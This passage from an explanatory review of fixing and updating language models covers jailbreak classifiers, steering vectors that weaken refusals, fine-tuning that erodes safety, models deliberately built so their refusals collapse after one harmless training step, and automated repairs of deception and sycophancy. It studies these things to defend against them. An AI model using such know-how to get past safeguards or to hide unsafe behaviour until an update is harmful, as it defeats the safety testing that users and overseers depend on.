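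MT-Bench is a poor guide to the real false positive rate, because it consists of 80 demanding questions and the messages people send to a chatbot are much more varied. The probe's 20 percent rate represents only 16 wrongly flagged questions. Llama Guard 2 flagged none, but a classifier that wrongly flags 3.7 percent of harmless requests would still have a one in 20 chance of flagging none out of 80. With a 3.7 percent false positive rate, it would interrupt about 37,000 of the harmless requests in the example. The experiment also doesn't show how well a probe would work on a current commercial model, whose activations may separate harmful requests from harmless ones more clearly than those of a small model from 2023.

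### Blocking an attack after one example

A provider with a good enough classifier can block the request and does not need a vector. RapidResponseBench, a benchmark that Peng and colleagues published in 2024, measures how quickly such a classifier can learn about a new attack. It covers six families of jailbreaks. For each, the researchers gave the defender one or more successful examples and had a language model write 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful subjects. They then compared five defences.

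| Defence | How it uses the examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | A language model writes patterns that match the attacks | Cut success more than fifteenfold after one example, but did much worse on altered attacks |
| Fine-tuned classifier | The examples become further training data for the classifier that screens requests | Best on both the observed attacks and altered ones |
| Simple classifier on text summaries | It learns from numerical summaries of the prompts | Also much weaker on altered attacks |
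| Classifier with examples in view | It sees the five most similar known attacks each time it judges a request | Lost less on altered attacks than the pattern filter |
| Protective text | A language model writes a passage that the system adds to user prompts | Sometimes did better on altered attacks, but gained little from more imitations |

After one example from each family, the fine-tuned classifier reduced attack success by an average of 99.6 percent on new attacks of the same kind and 93.6 percent on altered versions, across GPT-4o and two small open models. An attack that had worked half the time would work 0.2 percent of the time, or 3.2 percent in an altered version. Much of the gain came from the imitations. The average success rate over both kinds of attack was 12 percent with only the observed examples, repeated to fill out the training set, and about 1.3 percent with 1,000 imitations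 per family.

All five defences refused more harmless requests than the original system did. The increase was smallest for the fine-tuned classifier, whose threshold the researchers had set to keep refusals at their earlier level. The test favoured this classifier in two ways. The researchers measured refusals on messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the classifier's new training data included harmless messages from the same collection. The original classifier had probably not been trained on WildChat. The collection had also been filtered for inappropriate content, so it probably held few of the borderline requests that are hardest to classify, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

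The fixed set of attacks is a greater weakness. The researchers wrote the altered versions in advance, all of them came from families the defence had already seen, and nobody studied the updated classifier and tried to beat it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the method might design an attack to evade it. The experiment also gave the defender a successful jailbreak at the start, so it could not measure how long a provider would take to notice a new attack in live traffic.

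In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained classifiers on artificial examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. People then spent more than 3,000 estimated hours trying to get past the classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that made the protected model answer most of the forbidden questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected one. However, they tested an early version that refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A revised version raised refusals in Anthropic's live traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model, but Anthropic evaluated it with automated tests and did not repeat the long human trial.

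Its successor, which Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reduces both computation and refusals. A light classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which reads the question and the answer together. Anthropic reports that this takes one fortieth of the computation needed to run a full classifier on every exchange, and that the system refuses 0.05 percent of live traffic. At that rate, it would catch about 500 of the harmless requests in the example above, compared with 199,800 for the probe on Llama-2. These figures come from the company that sells the model, and the classifiers cover only a narrow range of severe dangers, such as chemical weapons. Still, they show that classifiers can achieve a false positive rate well below the 20 percent in the steering experiment. However, a block denies an answer to every harmless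 request it catches, while a weak steering vector may still allow useful answers to many of them.

### A patch that reaches everyone

The patch that Arif and colleagues developed has no trigger, so it acts on every input. They trained it in two stages, first to imitate a safer model's answers and then to prefer those answers to the original model's unsafe ones. Imitation alone left the model fluent but still fairly toxic, while preference training alone reduced toxicity but made the text less readable.

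The clearest results come from tests on prompts that tend to make a model produce toxic text. The researchers sampled several continuations of each prompt and counted the prompt as a failure if at least one was toxic. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Prompts with a toxic continuation, before and after | MMLU score, before and after |
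|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5%, 18.3% | 45.7%, 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8%, 23.3% | 66.0%, 65.9% |
| Aya-23-8B | 88.3%, 1.7% | 49.4%, 44.0% |

The patch removed most of the toxicity from the two Llama models with little loss of knowledge. It removed nearly all of the toxicity from Aya-23, but that model's MMLU score fell by more than five points, and its score on computer security questions fell from 66 to 52 percent. Even customers who never encountered toxic text would have to accept that loss. On Llama-2, a LoRA adapter trained on the same data cut toxicity by 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the patch. The adapter slowed the model by 24 percent and the patch by only 2.5 percent, though engineers can usually avoid an adapter's delay by merging it into the weights.

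The results on harmful requests are less informative, because a model that refused everything would have done just as well. Arif and colleagues first fine-tuned three models to be compliant, and these gave unsafe answers to between 68 and 70 percent of 320 harmful requests. With the patch, the figure was zero, including under three kinds of jailbreak, one of which adapted to the model's replies but had only five tries. The researchers do not report how often models with this patch refused harmless requests. The patched models' text also matched the measured fluency of the safer models they imitated to four decimal places, as would happen if both had given the same stock refusals.

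The experiments also tested what happens when patches accumulate, a concern of critics of targeted fixes. With one patch for toxicity, 43 percent of the test prompts still drew toxic text from Llama-2. The researchers then trained that patch further to reduce gender bias, mixing in old examples to keep it from forgetting its first task, and the toxic share rose to 58 percent. After a third round of training, on refusing harmful requests, the share reached 85 percent. Freezing each finished patch and placing a new one beside it worked worse, with a toxic share of 93 percent. When the researchers averaged three separate patches, 99 percent of the prompts drew toxic text and only 8 percent of harmful requests got a safe answer, about the same as with no patch.

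These figures show that later patches overwrote earlier ones even though the model's weights never changed, which contradicts Arif and colleagues' description of their patches as "composable". The problem may be specific to small patches that all act on the same part of the input, and separate classifiers might not interfere with each other like this. But a provider that used such patches to fix one fault per month would have to retest every earlier repair each time.

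### Removing one habit from the weights

Some faults appear in response to ordinary requests, so a classifier that looks for suspicious users cannot find them. For instance, a model asked for code may recommend a software package that does not exist. This becomes a security problem if someone publishes malicious software under the invented name. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) tried to train two coding models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop inventing packages without changing their other behavior. Their method, adaptive unlearning, changes all the weights, so it counts as retraining despite its narrow aim.

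The system asks the model for code and for the packages that the code needs, then looks up each name in a saved copy of the public registry for the programming language Python. It sorts the tokens of the answer into names that exist, names that do not, and everything else. Each group gets its own term in the quantity that training tries to minimise:

L = 1.00 × L(real names) + 1.25 × L(invented names) + 1.00 × L(other text)

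The first term makes real names more likely, the second makes invented names less likely, and the third keeps the surrounding text close to what the model would have written before. In an early version without the third term, the model's coding ability deteriorated badly. The system trains the model on each batch of answers several times before it collects new ones. When a prompt no longer produces invented names, the system rewords it so that the model does not learn to avoid them for only one phrasing. Without the rewording, invented names made up more than 10 percent of recommendations in a test on new prompts.

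On the model with 7 billion parameters, the share of invented packages fell from 21.2 to 2.6 percent, and the average score on four coding tests rose slightly, from 67.0 to 68.6. On the model with 16 billion parameters, the share of invented packages fell from 27.8 to 6.1 percent, but the average coding score dropped from 77.4 to 73.2. Spracklen and colleagues suspect that the larger model's design is the cause. It uses only about 2.4 billion of its parameters for any one token, so each part gets a weaker and more fragmented training signal. They did not test this explanation.

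They call the method "surgical", and in the smaller model it did change package recommendations much more than code, with an average KL divergence from the original model of 1.42 for package questions and 0.08 for code. For general instructions, however, the divergence was 0.99, more than two thirds of that for package questions, the behaviour they were trying to alter. A high divergence means different answers, though not necessarily worse ones, and advocates of targeted fixes want to avoid such changes. A cruder form of unlearning that pushed the model away from invented names left 7.2 percent of them in place, with a divergence of only 0.07 on general instructions and no loss in coding. A developer who cared more about stability than about removing the last few percent of invented names might reasonably choose it.

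The test is also weak evidence of how the method would perform on the variety of requests a public service receives. The researchers trained the model on 20 prompts chosen because they produced many invented names, and the 40 test prompts were rewordings of the same 20 tasks, so the model had already practised every task in the test. The method also carries a security risk, because if an attacker has already registered an invented name, the lookup finds it and training then makes the model more likely to recommend the malicious package.

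Software could also fix this fault without changing the weights, by checking every package name before the user sees it. Spracklen and colleagues object that such a filter needs access to the registry and delays each answer, and that the model may invent another name when asked to try again. Their own repair is in the weights, so it stays in place wherever the model runs, even in products without a filter. But a provider that controls its own service could apply the filter only to answers that mention packages and check them against an up-to-date registry, so the case for changing the weights is strongest when other people run the model.

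### When a harmless vector weakens refusals

The experiments so far measured side effects mainly as a loss of quality. A targeted fix can also weaken the model's safety, even if its purpose is unrelated to safety. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steering Externalities* with two kinds of vector that a developer might use. One made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests, and the other made it answer in JSON, a structured text format that programs can easily read. Both came entirely from harmless examples, and attackers had no access to them.

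The vectors had the intended effects on three small open models. On Gemma-7B-it, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18 to 1 percent, and on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share of correctly formatted JSON answers rose from 61 to 74 percent. The researchers then sent each model 400 harmful requests, first unmodified and then using an automated jailbreak method that revises its attempts based on the model's answers.

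| Model | Vector | Harmful answers to direct requests | Harmful answers under the automated jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| | JSON | 11.5% | 88.8% |
| | Fewer refusals | 16.0% | 94.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| | JSON | 20.0% | 79.5% |
| | Fewer refusals | 38.5% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-7B-it | None | 3.2% | 71.0% |
| | JSON | 15.5% | 90.2% |
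| | Fewer refusals | 25.5% | 93.5% |

The vector against refusals also suppressed some refusals the developer wanted to keep, which is not very surprising. The JSON result is more worrying because a formatting preference has no obvious connection with safety. Xiong and colleagues explain both results by the vectors' effect on the first few words of the answer. Safety training works largely by making the model open with a refusal, and a vector that favours a helpful or structured opening makes that less likely. Once an answer begins cooperatively, the model tends to continue that way. They also found that the vectors moved the model's internal representation of harmful requests closer to that of harmless ones.

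The automated jailbreak already succeeded at least 71 percent of the time against the unsteered models, so the steering mattered more for people who made harmful requests without a jailbreak. The experiment did not include the classifiers that commercial services put in front of models like these, so the size of the effect might be quite different in a real product. The finding undermines the idea that a developer can skip the safety tests because the weights have not changed. It does not favour retraining over steering, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

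Xiong and colleagues steered every request. A provider could limit the damage by adding the JSON vector only when a user asks for JSON, which would leave all other conversations unchanged. This would protect ordinary users from the side effects, but an attacker who discovered the trigger could still exploit the weakness by asking for JSON.

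## Laboratory experiments on what retraining disturbs

A provider can apply a steering vector to only some requests, but it uses retrained weights for all of them. Developers usually judge a retrained version by its average score, which can rise even if the model now fails some tasks it used to solve. Suppose the old version of a model solves 800 of 1,000 tasks, and the new version solves 100 of the tasks the old one failed but fails 60 that the old one solved. The average score rises from 80% to 84%, but a customer who relied on any of those 60 tasks is worse off.

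Each of the 60 is a negative flip, a test item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways:

60 / 800 = 7.5% of what used to work

60 / 1,000 = 6% of all tasks

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide the number of tasks lost in an update by the number the old model solved, while Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, divide it by the total number of tasks. The first method comes closer to what an existing customer wants to know. The choice matters most when the old model was weak. If it had solved only 100 of 1,000 tasks and the new version lost 60 of those, the rate would be 60 percent by the first method and 6 percent by the second.

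### From prediction churn to negative flips

Engineers noticed this problem long before chatbots. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) uses the term "prediction churn" for predictions that change when a network is retrained, even if engineers altered little or nothing beforehand. Two training runs of the same network get different examples right, especially unusual ones. The paper reports a test of one remedy on a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo. Two copies of the network trained side by side, each learning partly from the other's predictions, and churn fell by 35 percent. Another remedy is to train the new model to imitate the old one. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) traces this method to 2016 work by Milani Fard and colleagues.

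Some churn is welcome, since a wrong answer may become right. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) therefore concentrates on negative flips and treats a change from one wrong answer to another as harmless. Echterhoff and colleagues disagree that such a change is harmless. People learn how a model tends to fail and work around it, so a new kind of mistake can also cause them problems.

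Their experiment applied the idea to language models. They took four pairs of older and newer open models, such as Llama 1 and Llama 2, and used the same procedure to train a LoRA adapter for the same task on each model in a pair. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage, average accuracy hardly changed from Llama 1 (72.7 percent) to Llama 2 (72.9 percent). Yet 10.3 percent of all items went from right to wrong, which is about one in seven of the items Llama 1 had answered correctly. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 24.5 to 33.1 percent, but the newer model failed more than a third of the problems that the older one had solved.

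Echterhoff and colleagues then trained a "compatibility adapter" to reduce these flips. It starts as a copy of the new model's adapter and trains further on the same task, learning to imitate the new model when it predicts the next token correctly and the old model when it doesn't. On HellaSwag this cut negative flips by 40 percent, from 10.3 to 6.1 percent of items, and raised accuracy to 79.5 percent. Greater accuracy leaves fewer chances for negative flips, but it probably doesn't explain the whole reduction, because errors fell by only about a quarter.

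The method worked less well on the mathematics problems, where it reduced flips by only 11 percent for the same pair of models. When the old model was Phi 1, which solved 3 percent of those problems, learning from it lowered the new model's accuracy by three points. The gains were largest where the old and new models were about equally accurate, as they probably would be after a small repair to a released model. However, all four pairs involved a new base model, a much larger change than most repairs.

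### Negative flips in current models

A model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so an apparent regression in a single comparison may be due to chance. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) therefore asked three OpenAI models 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test made chance an unlikely explanation. When they shuffled the labels so that the versions no longer differed, they found no such changes.

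| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
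| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade made the model reliably worse at some questions, even where the average score rose. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, almost all of the fall in instruction-following came from formatting. The score fell by 3.9 points under the strict marking rules, but by only 0.04 when the marking program ignored small differences in layout. A person might not notice these differences, but they could break a program that expects an exact format.

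These rates probably overstate how often everyday tasks flip. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were often inconsistent, and rejected several popular ones because the models nearly always passed or nearly always failed the same questions. The upgrades also replaced one named model with another, so the rates can't be used to estimate the effect of a minor repair.

A provider might keep the old model and send it the requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that would identify these requests in advance, using updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On a small set of programming problems, the older models had solved between 43 and 125, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those. The new model's confidence was the best predictor of such failures on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For code and harder mathematics,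 comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same answer often helped. No sign worked for every task and every update. The comparison also requires running both models with access to their internal numbers, which usually only the provider has.

### Declaring in advance what an update may change

Counting negative flips requires the right answers, which live traffic doesn't include. Usama and Qadir propose a test that needs only the decisions of the old and new models. Their test suits existing rules for planned changes. The EU AI Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that a provider specified in its initial conformity assessment, and the US medical device regulator lets makers specify future modifications in advance. Both arrangements are of little use unless someone can check that an update stayed within the specified limits.

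Before training, the developer declares a "change envelope", the set of inputs on which the update is allowed to alter the model's behaviour. The envelope can be defined by a fixed rule, a description that a fixed model applies to each request, or a score with a set threshold. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of this definition so that nobody can change the envelope after seeing the results. After training, the old and new models receive the same requests. Any decision that differs outside the envelope counts as leakage, even if the new answer is better.

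The certificate then states that the leakage rate is below a chosen limit. If the true rate is above the limit, the chance of issuing a certificate anyway is at most α, typically 5 percent. Suppose the first t requests outside the envelope produce no differences at all. The upper bound on leakage is then roughly

ln[(t + 1)/α] / t

With α at 5 percent, the bound is about 2 percent after 457 requests and about 1 percent after 1,000. The operator can check after each request and stop as soon as the bound is low enough. Doing this with an ordinary statistical bound would be misleading. In simulations of updates exactly at a 2 percent limit, it wrongly certified a third of them.

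Usama and Qadir tried the test on several narrow updates made with LoRA adapters. One trained the model on 2,000 medical questions and another on 2,000 legal ones. A third taught it an invented office rule to file science and technology news under business. Usama and Qadir then compared decisions on multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields.

| Update | Model | Decisions changed inside the envelope | Decisions changed outside it | Net change in accuracy outside (points) | Outside decisions that switched between right and wrong |
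|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 22.1% | 9.9% | +1.1 | 7.7% |
| Medical | Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 15.9% | +0.8 | 12.6% |
| Legal | Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 9.5% | +0.2 | 7.4% |
| Legal | Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9% | 15.6% | −0.5 | 11.8% |
| Office rule | Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 21.8% | −10.5 | 18.0% |
| Office rule | Llama-3.1-8B | 25.4% | 30.5% | −11.0 | 23.7% |

The updates changed far more than they were meant to. Numerical noise explains little of this, since rerunning an unchanged model with its requests grouped differently altered fewer than 1 percent of decisions. Ten fine-tuned versions published by others showed the same pattern, changing 6 to 14 percent of decisions while average accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points. One of them, an adaptation for Russian, changed 14 percent of the decisions on English questions.

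The office rule did so much damage partly because science was always option D and business always option C in the training examples, and the models began to favor C on unrelated questions. Shuffling the options reduced leakage from 21.8 to 7.9 percent on Qwen and from 30.5 to 11.4 percent on Llama. A developer who tested only news articles would have missed the problem, because the model filed them as intended.

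These figures give a rough estimate of the share of harmless requests that get a worse answer after retraining. To do less damage, a targeted fix has to worsen a smaller share. After the medical update to Qwen, about 3.3 percent of the answers outside medicine went from right to wrong, and 4.4 percent went from wrong to right. The probe that Stickland and colleagues tested flagged 20 percent of harmless questions, so it would do less damage than the update only if steering spoiled fewer than about one in six of the answers it touched. A classifier that flagged 0.05 percent would do less damage even if every flagged request got a worse answer.

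The comparison somewhat favours the targeted fix, because it leaves out the answers that improved. The lost answers were also mostly ones in which the old model had low confidence. The medical and legal updates changed 50 to 60 percent of decisions that had been near ties, but less than 0.5 percent of those where one option had been far ahead. People are less likely to have relied on answers that were close to guesses.

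### Keeping an update within its limits

Usama and Qadir also found a way to reduce this leakage, which weakens the case for leaving the weights alone. Across 256 trained versions, leakage closely tracked the KL divergence between the old and new models on questions outside the envelope. The usual precautions, such as training for less time or mixing in some of the old model's answers, did not control that divergence well enough. They either left too much leakage or weakened the intended change.

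The remedy, called anchoring, adds the divergence to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L(task) + β × average KL(old model‖new model)

The average runs over ordinary prompts without known answers, and β sets how strongly the new model is held to the old one's decisions. KL-then-steer uses a similar idea to make a model tolerate steering vectors. With β at 1, leakage from the medical update fell from 9.9 to 3.3 percent on Qwen, and leakage from the office rule fell from 21.8 to 1.6 percent. The office rule kept its full effect, but the medical update lost part of its small benefit on Qwen. In a larger test, the original update raised medical accuracy by 2.8 points, and the anchored versions by 1.5 to 2.2.

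Anchoring also kept small changes from adding up. After four ordinary updates in a row, the models' decisions outside all the declared regions differed from the original in 19 percent of cases for Qwen and 41 percent for Llama. After four anchored updates, the figures were 4.3 and 5.8 percent. The formal guarantee weakens faster than the measured results because the limits for successive updates add together, so twenty updates each certified at 5 percent would have a combined limit of 100 percent, which guarantees nothing.

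An operator can avoid all leakage by sending only the relevant requests to the updated model. Usama and Qadir tested this by having a language model judge which requests were relevant. The model identified only 63 to 77 percent of the requests the update was meant for, and the operator lost 10 to 25 percent of the intended change. Anchored retraining allows a little leakage but applies to every relevant request.

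The certificate works only where the output is something like a decision, which seriously limits its use for chatbots. On 2,000 open-ended prompts, regrouping the requests changed the substance of 21 percent of Qwen's answers and 11 percent of Llama's, even without an update. Tiny numerical differences early in a long answer can change the rest of it. Ordinary updates changed 40 to 51 percent of these answers and anchored updates changed 23 to 36 percent. None of the updates could be certified.

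A low average can also hide concentrated damage. One anchored update, which taught Qwen a set of false facts, leaked only 5.3 percent overall but changed about nine in ten answers to questions about closely related subjects. Developers would have to declare such groups of related questions and test them separately.

### When training weakens refusals

A model that gives a different answer about tax law may only be inconvenient, but one that stops refusing dangerous requests is a safety failure. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how fine-tuning can cause such failures. In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could easily erase a model's refusals. Harmless examples can also weaken safety. Guan and colleagues did this in 2025 with examples that were unlike the rest of the training data, and Xie and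 colleagues found that as few as ten could be enough if the model trained on them until it overfitted.

Bad behaviour can also spread from one subject to others. In work first published in 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on narrow examples of misconduct and found that the models then misbehaved more broadly, an effect they called emergent misalignment. This matters for repairs because a developer may overlook a fault in the training data, and that fault may affect conversations unrelated to the data.

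Most of these experiments used data that a careful developer would avoid, such as harmful answers or a handful of examples repeated too often. Ordinary narrow training can have a much smaller effect. Usama and Qadir sent their medically trained models 720 unsafe requests, and between 1.4 and 2.1 percent of the decisions to refuse or comply changed (about 10 to 15 requests). Regrouping alone changed 0.3 to 1.0 percent. Anchoring made no measurable difference. The count includes changes in either direction, so it doesn't show that the models became less safe, and one kind of update on two small models is limited evidence.

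### Models built to fail after one update

Bakman and colleagues proved that black-box tests run before an update cannot guarantee how a model will behave afterwards, however many questions the testers ask. Such tests look only at the model's inputs and outputs.

A network with only two weights shows why. Its output is w₂ × w₁ × x, where x is the input, so it outputs x whether both weights are 1 or w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. But training adjusts each weight in proportion to the other, so a small training step changes the output in proportion to w₁² + w₂². That sum is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. The same step changes the second network's output about fifty times as much, and no test of its outputs before the step could have revealed the difference. Bakman and colleagues generalise this to larger networks, where someone can choose weights that leave the outputs unchanged but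 make one harmless training step produce a particular forbidden answer.

They then built such models from Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. The training minimised the sum of two errors:

L = L(current weights; safe answers) + L(weights after one harmless step; unsafe answers)

The model thus learned to behave well only until its next update. The harmless step used 32 general instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca. To see whether other data also triggered the failure, the researchers tried different Alpaca examples, another instruction dataset called Dolly, and school mathematics problems. The table shows the share of safe answers to about 500 harmful requests.

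| Model | Before the update | Same Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Constructed Llama | 95.4% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Ordinary Mistral | 85.2% | 80.9% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Constructed Mistral | 94.8% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

The constructed models looked as safe as the originals, but their safety collapsed after a single training step. In most cases they then also failed tests of honesty and of whether they would reveal information they were supposed to have forgotten. But after the step on Dolly, the constructed Llama stayed about as honest as before, and the constructed Mistral revealed little of the forgotten information. Training on mathematics problems caused little damage, and the researchers could not build a version that worked with a training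 step one tenth the size.

The constructed models prove that this failure is possible, but Bakman and colleagues do not claim that it is common in normal training. Their ordinary models are better evidence about normal updates. Llama's safety barely changed, but Mistral's share of safe answers fell by more than six percentage points after a single step on harmless data (Dolly or mathematics). That is far from a collapse, but more than a developer would want.

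A provider that retrains its own model cannot rely on safety tests of the old version. It has to test the new one, and would easily see the unsafe answers when it did. The danger is greater when someone downloads a model with good test results, fine-tunes it on company documents and deploys it without testing it again.

### Automated repairs of ten faults

Retraining can also repair faults without obvious damage elsewhere. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for repairs to ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and invented claims. Most of the work took place at Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing their results. Each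 attempt retrained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

The agents tried to raise a score based on how much of the remaining gap a method closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If training raised a model's rate of good behavior from 60 to 90 percent, it closed three quarters of the gap to 100 percent. The agents had three to five tests for each fault. The study combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement, so a method could not succeed by fixing only one form of the fault.

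For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the result on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced almost all of the faults in simulated conversations of up to five turns. The repair did not generalise when the agents had only one test to improve. This supports the argument that a repair to the weights can extend to new cases, provided the developer targets the fault in several forms.

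The evidence about side effects is weaker. Anthropic's summary of the study describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities", while the paper claims only that they "largely" preserved capabilities. The researchers tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected a method only if the confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the original model's, so a moderate loss could pass. Because the scores were averages, a method could also pass and still produce many negative flips. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have harmed abilities they did not measure.

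The researchers also warn that repairing one fault can worsen another, so in a further experiment they had Claude Sonnet 5 address all ten faults together. It worked on an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The researchers rejected any method that made one of the faults significantly worse or made the model refuse more harmless requests. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best method reached an alignment score of 65 percent with only about 2,400 training examples. The released model scored 72 percent.

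That result suggests that a small amount of well-chosen training can substantially improve a large commercial model. But the model was unfinished and had no users whose work the training could disturb, so this was not quite a test of repairing a released model. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further reinforcement learning.

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) report in *A3* that fine-tuning by an automated agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.

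### How far small experiments resemble full post-training

Most of these experiments trained a small model on one task with at most a few thousand examples. Full post-training uses far more data. Chen and colleagues cite about 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers for Tülu 3, an open training recipe, and more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. A laboratory also trains on many subjects at once, which may keep the model from drifting as far as it does when it is trained only on medical questions. But a large update combines many changes, so more can go wrong, as OpenAI found with its faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025.

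Larger models still leak, at least up to 72 billion parameters. Leakage from the medical update fell only from 8.4–9.9 percent on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen to 6.9–7.5 percent on the 72-billion-parameter version, and leakage from the office rule did not decline steadily with size. Anchoring also worked on the larger model, reducing leakage to less than 3 percent for both updates.

The kind of training may matter more than the size of the model. Usama and Qadir used reinforcement learning, which laboratories use heavily, to train two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Only 0.8 to 2.0 percent of multiple-choice decisions outside mathematics changed, but these models already solved most of the problems, so they had little to learn. A weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters gained eight points in mathematics, and 36 percent of its short factual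 answers changed in substance, compared with about 6 percent from regrouping alone. Anchoring on both multiple-choice and free-form prompts cut that 36 percent to 12 percent and kept the gain in mathematics.

Evidence from full post-training is scarcer and harder to interpret. Xu and Wu's measurements show that upgrades made with OpenAI's complete process still produce reliable regressions, but outsiders cannot tell which part of the process caused them. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has become less common in successive production models. It suspects that changes to its reinforcement learning and alignment training caused the decline, though it could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning.

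## What adversarial training and red-teaming catch before release

Developers accept some of this disturbance because they expect retraining to remove dangerous faults, ideally before release. But they can only train against faults they know about. Their tests cover a tiny fraction of the requests a popular service will answer, and attackers look for the inputs nobody tested.

### What a clean test result proves

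Suppose a developer sends a model 100,000 independent test requests and finds no failures. The true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance of finding no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 100,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 100,000. It could still fail up to 30,000 times in a billion requests. To lower the limit to one failure per billion requests, the developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

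Testing is much better at finding common faults. If a fault appears once in 1,000 requests, 5,000 tests have only a 0.7 percent chance of missing it. A developer can therefore expect to find most faults that appear regularly in ordinary use, provided it tests for them. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

The formula also assumes that the test requests resemble those the model receives after release. This assumption fails when customers put the model to a new use or attackers deliberately send unusual requests. An attacker who finds a rare request that works can repeat or publish it, and the number of failures can then rise far above 30,000.

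### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A developer can learn more from a small test by measuring how likely each request is to cause a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model picks its words partly by chance, so a request that it refuses today may work on the thousandth try. They call the chance that a request produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests tends to grow in a fairly regular way as the set gets larger.

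With invented numbers, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in a million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will succeed about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. The method converts each probability p into a score,

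s = −ln(−ln p)

and the pattern then becomes a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Danger can also build up without any single request standing out. If the model answers each request once, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For 100,000 requests that each have a one in 50,000 chance, this comes to about 86 percent.

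To check the forecasts, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to predict the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

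Most of these tests measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled real answers and checked them for key information. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would work on more than half of tries.

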